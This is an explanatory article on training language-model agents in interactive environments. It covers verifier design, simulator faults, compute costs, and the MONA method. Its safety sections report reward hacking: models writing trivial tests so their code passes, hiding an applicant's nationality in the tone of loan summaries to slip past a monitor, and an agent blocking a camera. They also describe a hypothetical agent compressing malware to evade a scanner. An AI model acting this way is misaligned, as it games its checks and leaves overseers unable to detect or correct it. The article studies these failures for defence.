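Training a model on one task can remove its ability on another. In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, WebShop and three tasks that involve databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). A version trained only on WebShop scored 60.3% there but 0% on ALFWorld, where the untrained model had scored 8.7%.

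Training one model on all five tasks solved this problem. It averaged 67.7%, almost the same as using the best of the five specialists for each task (67.8%). But training on the five environments added little general skill. On BFCL-v3, a test of calling software functions that was not in the training, a larger model trained the same way improved only from 59.9% to 61.4% overall and from 16.2% to 19.2% on the multi-turn part. The Surge AI study found larger gains outside its training tasks, although its model had also been trained to imitate a stronger one.

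OpenAI's early work also suggests that environments are not enough. According to Yao, its original plan was to turn games, websites and eventually whole computers into environments and then solve them with reinforcement learning. The plan produced strong results in the video game Dota and with robotic hands, but it never came close to solving web navigation, and agents trained in one domain didn't transfer to others.

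Yao thinks the missing ingredient was general knowledge from pretraining on language, together with the ability to reason in words before acting. In 2019, Yao trained an agent built on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not transfer what it learned to new ones. If Yao is right, the reasoning that models practice on mathematics may help make interactive training work, so the two kinds of training would complement each other.

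### Checking the state a task leaves behind

A mathematics checker reads one answer, whereas the grader for a stateful task has to inspect the environment after the agent finishes. The evidence may be in a document, a database or an application's settings.

The team behind *UI-Mate* builds each training task with a starting state E_0, a completed state E\* for reference, and a verifier R, which is a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every task has to satisfy two conditions:

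R(E_0) = 0 and R(E\*) = 1

The verifier must reject the starting state, or an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing. It must also accept the reference state, or even a correct run might earn nothing.

Suppose the task is to export the March invoices as a PDF file to a folder called Reports. The folder is empty at the start, and in the reference state it contains that PDF. A verifier that only checks whether the folder contains a PDF would correctly reject the starting state and accept the reference state, but it would also accept the February invoices. A verifier that requires the exact file name from the reference state would also judge both states correctly, but it would reject a correct export under another name, even though the task didn't specify a name.

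To test whether a verifier is too lax, the Tencent team changes a successful state into a plausible failure, such as a PDF for the wrong month, and checks that the verifier rejects it. To test whether it is too strict, they construct a different but legitimate solution and check that the verifier accepts it.

They also use separate AI agents to build the task and write the verifier. The second agent sees the specification and the resulting state, but not how the reference solution came about, so its verifier is less likely to reward one particular method. When real runs expose a fault, they repair the task and repeat all the tests.

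Even a verifier that passes these tests can miss damage elsewhere. An agent might export the right invoices but delete the originals, and a verifier that checks only the Reports folder would give it full marks. The verifier could require everything else to stay the same, but ordinary software changes logs, caches and recent-file lists all the time, so that rule would fail good runs.

A verifier's small error rate matters more when tasks are hard. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of failed runs. If the agent truly succeeds half the time, about 5% of the rewarded runs are failures. But on long tasks, agents often start training with success rates as low as 2%. The verifier then accepts those 2% of runs and another 4.9% by mistake, so 71% of the rewarded runs are failures.

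If mistakes in the reward are random, they mostly add noise, and training still favors real success on average. But if a particular behavior triggers them, training will make that behavior more common. The Tencent team lists rewards that respond to a shortcut among the faults that real agent-training runs have exposed.

### Simulators that crash, and worlds that are too simple

The environment around the verifier can be faulty too. *AgentGym-RL* trains Qwen models in five environments: the simulated websites of WebArena, questions that require a search engine, the crafting game TextCraft, the grid world BabyAI and the simulated science experiments of SciWorld. The researchers had to repair several of these first. TextCraft had a memory leak that eventually crashed it, and a similar leak in SciWorld's internal clock made long episodes unstable. WebArena needed a way to restore every web server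 to its original state after each episode, so that one agent's changes would not affect the next agent.

Faults like these can distort what a model learns. If a crash counts as a failure, training penalizes the model for the simulator's error. The UI-Mate team discards runs that the environment has corrupted, which is sensible when crashes are unrelated to the agent's actions. But in a simulator with a memory leak, long episodes would crash more often, so discarding crashed runs would disproportionately remove the long episodes that the environment is supposed to provide.

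The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. It also includes OpenAI's o3, which was not trained on these tasks in the study, for comparison. The "growing limit" column gives results for a method that starts with few turns per episode and allows more as training goes on.

| Environment | Untrained | Standard training | Growing limit | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
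| WebArena | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Search questions | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| SciWorld | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 |

With the growing limit, the model gained 30 to 56 points in the three simulated worlds and 16 to 20 points on websites and search. The researchers explain the difference by saying that trial and error works best where rules are clear and success is easy to discover. Websites and search results are messier. This complicates the argument, because training worked best in the environments that least resemble the work people want done.

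Part of the difference may come from learning to operate a simulator. On SciWorld, DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.5%, while the older Llama-3.1-70B scored 25%. R1 is the stronger reasoner, so its low score probably reflects trouble with the interface. A model that starts at 1.5% for the same reason could improve a lot by learning the commands.

Some of the comparisons also depend on very few tasks. The category scores imply about 50 test tasks for WebArena and 90 for BabyAI, so the lead over o3 on BabyAI is two tasks. The researchers say their agents do well in the environments used for training, and they leave adapting to new environments and tools for future work.

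Making environments more realistic takes deliberate effort, because the easiest tasks to build are short and use one application. The UI-Mate team found that documents written by a language model tend to be shorter and more uniform than real ones and can contain placeholders, which gives agents shortcuts. So they fill many tasks with real documents, spreadsheets and images, and vary details such as the desktop layout. They also track which skills their tasks cover so they can generate more tasks for the neglected skills.

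After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on this material, UI-Mate fully completed 41.0% of 100 long office tasks, compared with 23.3% for the Qwen model it started from. Its average progress through the tasks was 76.9%, so it partly finished many of the tasks it failed. These tasks are closer to real work than a grid world is, but the same team designed both the training and the test.

### What interaction costs

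Interactive training is also harder to run because episodes vary more in length. Written answers to a problem take roughly similar amounts of time, but some interactive episodes last many times longer than others. Suppose a trainer runs eight episodes in parallel, and seven take one minute while the eighth takes ten. If the trainer waits for all eight before updating the model, seven slots sit idle for nine minutes each, which wastes 63 of the 80 slot-minutes.

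Zhang, Liu and colleagues avoid this by generating episodes and updating the model on separate groups of processors. The updates use whatever episodes are ready. The drawback is that some episodes come from a slightly older version of the model, so the researchers limit how many can wait in the queue. They also run each environment in its own container, an isolated software package, so one crash doesn't stop the others. A central controller manages thousands of episodes at once.

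A model trained on several kinds of task may improve quickly on one and hardly at all on another. To balance them, Zhang, Liu and colleagues rescale the advantages separately for each task. In one comparison, removing this step lowered the average score from 65.0% to 59.4%.

Long episodes can make training unstable. In AgentGym-RL, a model allowed ten turns per search question from the start learned quickly and then collapsed. With five turns, it learned steadily but stopped improving at a lower level. Raising the limit in stages avoided both problems, and it saved computation because the early episodes were short.

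For a large laboratory, this is ordinary engineering work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used their system to raise the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.2% to 70.4% on the five training tasks. The work is a heavier burden for small research groups, which helps explain why so many studies still test new algorithms on mathematics. Adding chance events would increase that burden.

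### The safety objection

A more serious problem is that rewarding final outcomes over many turns can teach a model strategies that the people overseeing it don't understand. An outcome reward reinforces everything that led to a high score, whether or not anyone knows why it worked.

In Go, a strategy that baffles people is welcome, because the rules define winning exactly. In its second game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. In an office task with an imperfect verifier, an equally baffling strategy might be brilliant or might exploit the verifier, and an overseer may be unable to tell which.

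Long episodes make this worse because an early action can affect how the trainer judges a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call the result *multi-step reward hacking*. The agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. Each step may look harmless to someone who checks the steps one at a time.

The usual response to reward hacking is to notice the bad behavior and change the reward. This fails if nobody notices, and it can backfire if the training reward penalizes getting caught. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software. If the trainer penalizes the agent when a scanner detects the code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

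Training on one-turn problems avoids this danger. The model has no later turn to influence, so training can't reward it for setting one up. Berseth treats the single turn as a limitation of RLVR benchmarks, but it is also a safeguard in this respect, although the model can still cheat within its one answer.

### MONA's remedy

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. When the agent chooses an action a in state s, MONA leaves out the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would count and replaces them with an overseer's opinion. The agent maximizes

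r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. In the drive to the station, an instructor would approve a turn because it looks sensible, not because the car later arrived early. The driver can still learn to plan ahead, but gains nothing from a trick whose benefit the instructor can't foresee.

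Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments they built to make multi-step hacking possible. The first two use Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps each.

The model turns a programming problem into test cases and then writes a program, which is rewarded for how many of those tests it passes. A language model rewards the tests for correctness, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, for instance with the same output every time, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the programs were better, though the measured reward was lower.

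Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training let the program's reward reinforce the tests that came before it. The result held across ten training runs, although the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to give it room to improve.

The model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality.

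The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without information about the applicant's nationality. It conveyed nationality covertly through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income just above her expenses, it wrote a summary praising her low debt. For an otherwise identical English applicant, who was marked for rejection in the data, it wrote a warning that she had very little money left over. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the model's reward fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its reward.

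In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still used its hidden code. The model was probably reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code in two steps, but not that monitoring causes it.

In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole and then push in the first as well. The second box adds 1, so the trick increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that took enough future steps into account learned the trick, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. Both agents were simple planning algorithms, not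 language models.

### What the remedy gives up

MONA agents earn less measured reward almost by definition, because they don't optimize the total. They would be unlikely to discover a move whose value the overseer couldn't foresee, as AlphaGo did. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025 and advised better monitoring instead. Models have since become much better at long tasks, as their results on ARC-AGI-3 show, so that advice may no longer hold.

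MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks, but a model may still carry one out because of some other part of its training.

The approval must also be independent of outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by the quality of the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The hidden code came back, because the summary's tone also affected the frozen copy's decisions.

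A trainer who tries to find out exactly which actions led to success gives up some of the protection that MONA offers. VinePPO and GiGPO assign credit more accurately because they judge an action by its consequences, but for the same reason they could also reward a hack that nobody understands.

In some tasks, performance may fall only slightly or not at all. The solver-graded training that Yuan and colleagues used on three games has much the same structure as MONA, and it beat GRPO in all of them. But the solvers already played far better than the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where the model might find something its judge would miss.

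Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about correcting rewards during training. They suggest a reward function that combines measurements from the world according to what the user wants, and that changes when people show concern or dissatisfaction. They acknowledge that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, but expect that people could often correct a bad reward step by step. This would work for harm that people can see, but in the loan task the monitor detected nothing wrong.

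They also expect real-world experience to slow progress, since a drug trial, for example, can't be rushed. Simulated environments remove this limit because a trainer can run thousands of episodes at once.

### Why short tests cannot settle the matter

Defenders of richer environments can reply that avoiding long tasks makes long-term misbehavior harder to find without removing it. In a benchmark where a model answers only once, for example, it can't write easy tests for a program it will write later. If developers test only on such benchmarks and then release the model as an agent, its users will be the first to see how it behaves over many turns. Several laboratories already train on interactive tasks, so their models may have learned multi-step hacks that no short test could reveal.

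The reply is a convincing argument for testing, but it doesn't justify training on long tasks with outcome rewards, which creates the incentive. The tests also don't have to be long, since two linked steps were enough to expose both hacks that Farquhar and colleagues found in language models.

### Three middle courses

Developers could keep interactive environments for evaluation only. Small environments are enough for many purposes, take little compute to run, and are easy to reset. They can also reveal a hidden strategy that nobody can read. The loan experiment did this by changing one fact that should have made no difference and checking whether the decision changed. However, the tester has to guess which fact to change, and a model that behaves well in a small environment may still misbehave in a larger one. Evaluation alone also doesn't improve the model's skill, and it stops being an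 independent check if someone later trains on the same tasks.

Step-by-step approval trains the skill while removing the reward for plans that the overseer doesn't understand. It requires an overseer who can judge single steps well, which is difficult in the unfamiliar situations where an agent would be most useful. Developers can also have the agent look ahead by more than one step but not all the way to the end. In the camera world, when the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to consider more future steps to do the task at all, but within a certain range it still did the task without blocking the camera. The researchers found that range easily because they already knew the hack.

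**Mixed training** combines written problems with interactive ones, or several kinds of interactive task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that mixing can prevent training in one environment from erasing skills needed in another, but they mixed only interactive tasks. Yuan and colleagues combined mathematics with games, and the games improved the model's results on household tasks only when a solver graded each move. Mixing does not remove the safety problem, because the interactive part still rewards any behavior that earns a high final score.

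Developers can combine these approaches, and the quality of the grader is a reasonable guide to which one a task needs. The rules of Sokoban define success completely, so outcome rewards carry little risk even when the agent finds a surprising solution. In an office task whose verifier checks only one folder, a surprising solution is a reason to look at what else the agent did. Approval of single steps is more useful for that kind of task, as are tests in which a hack is possible and the developers know what it would look like.
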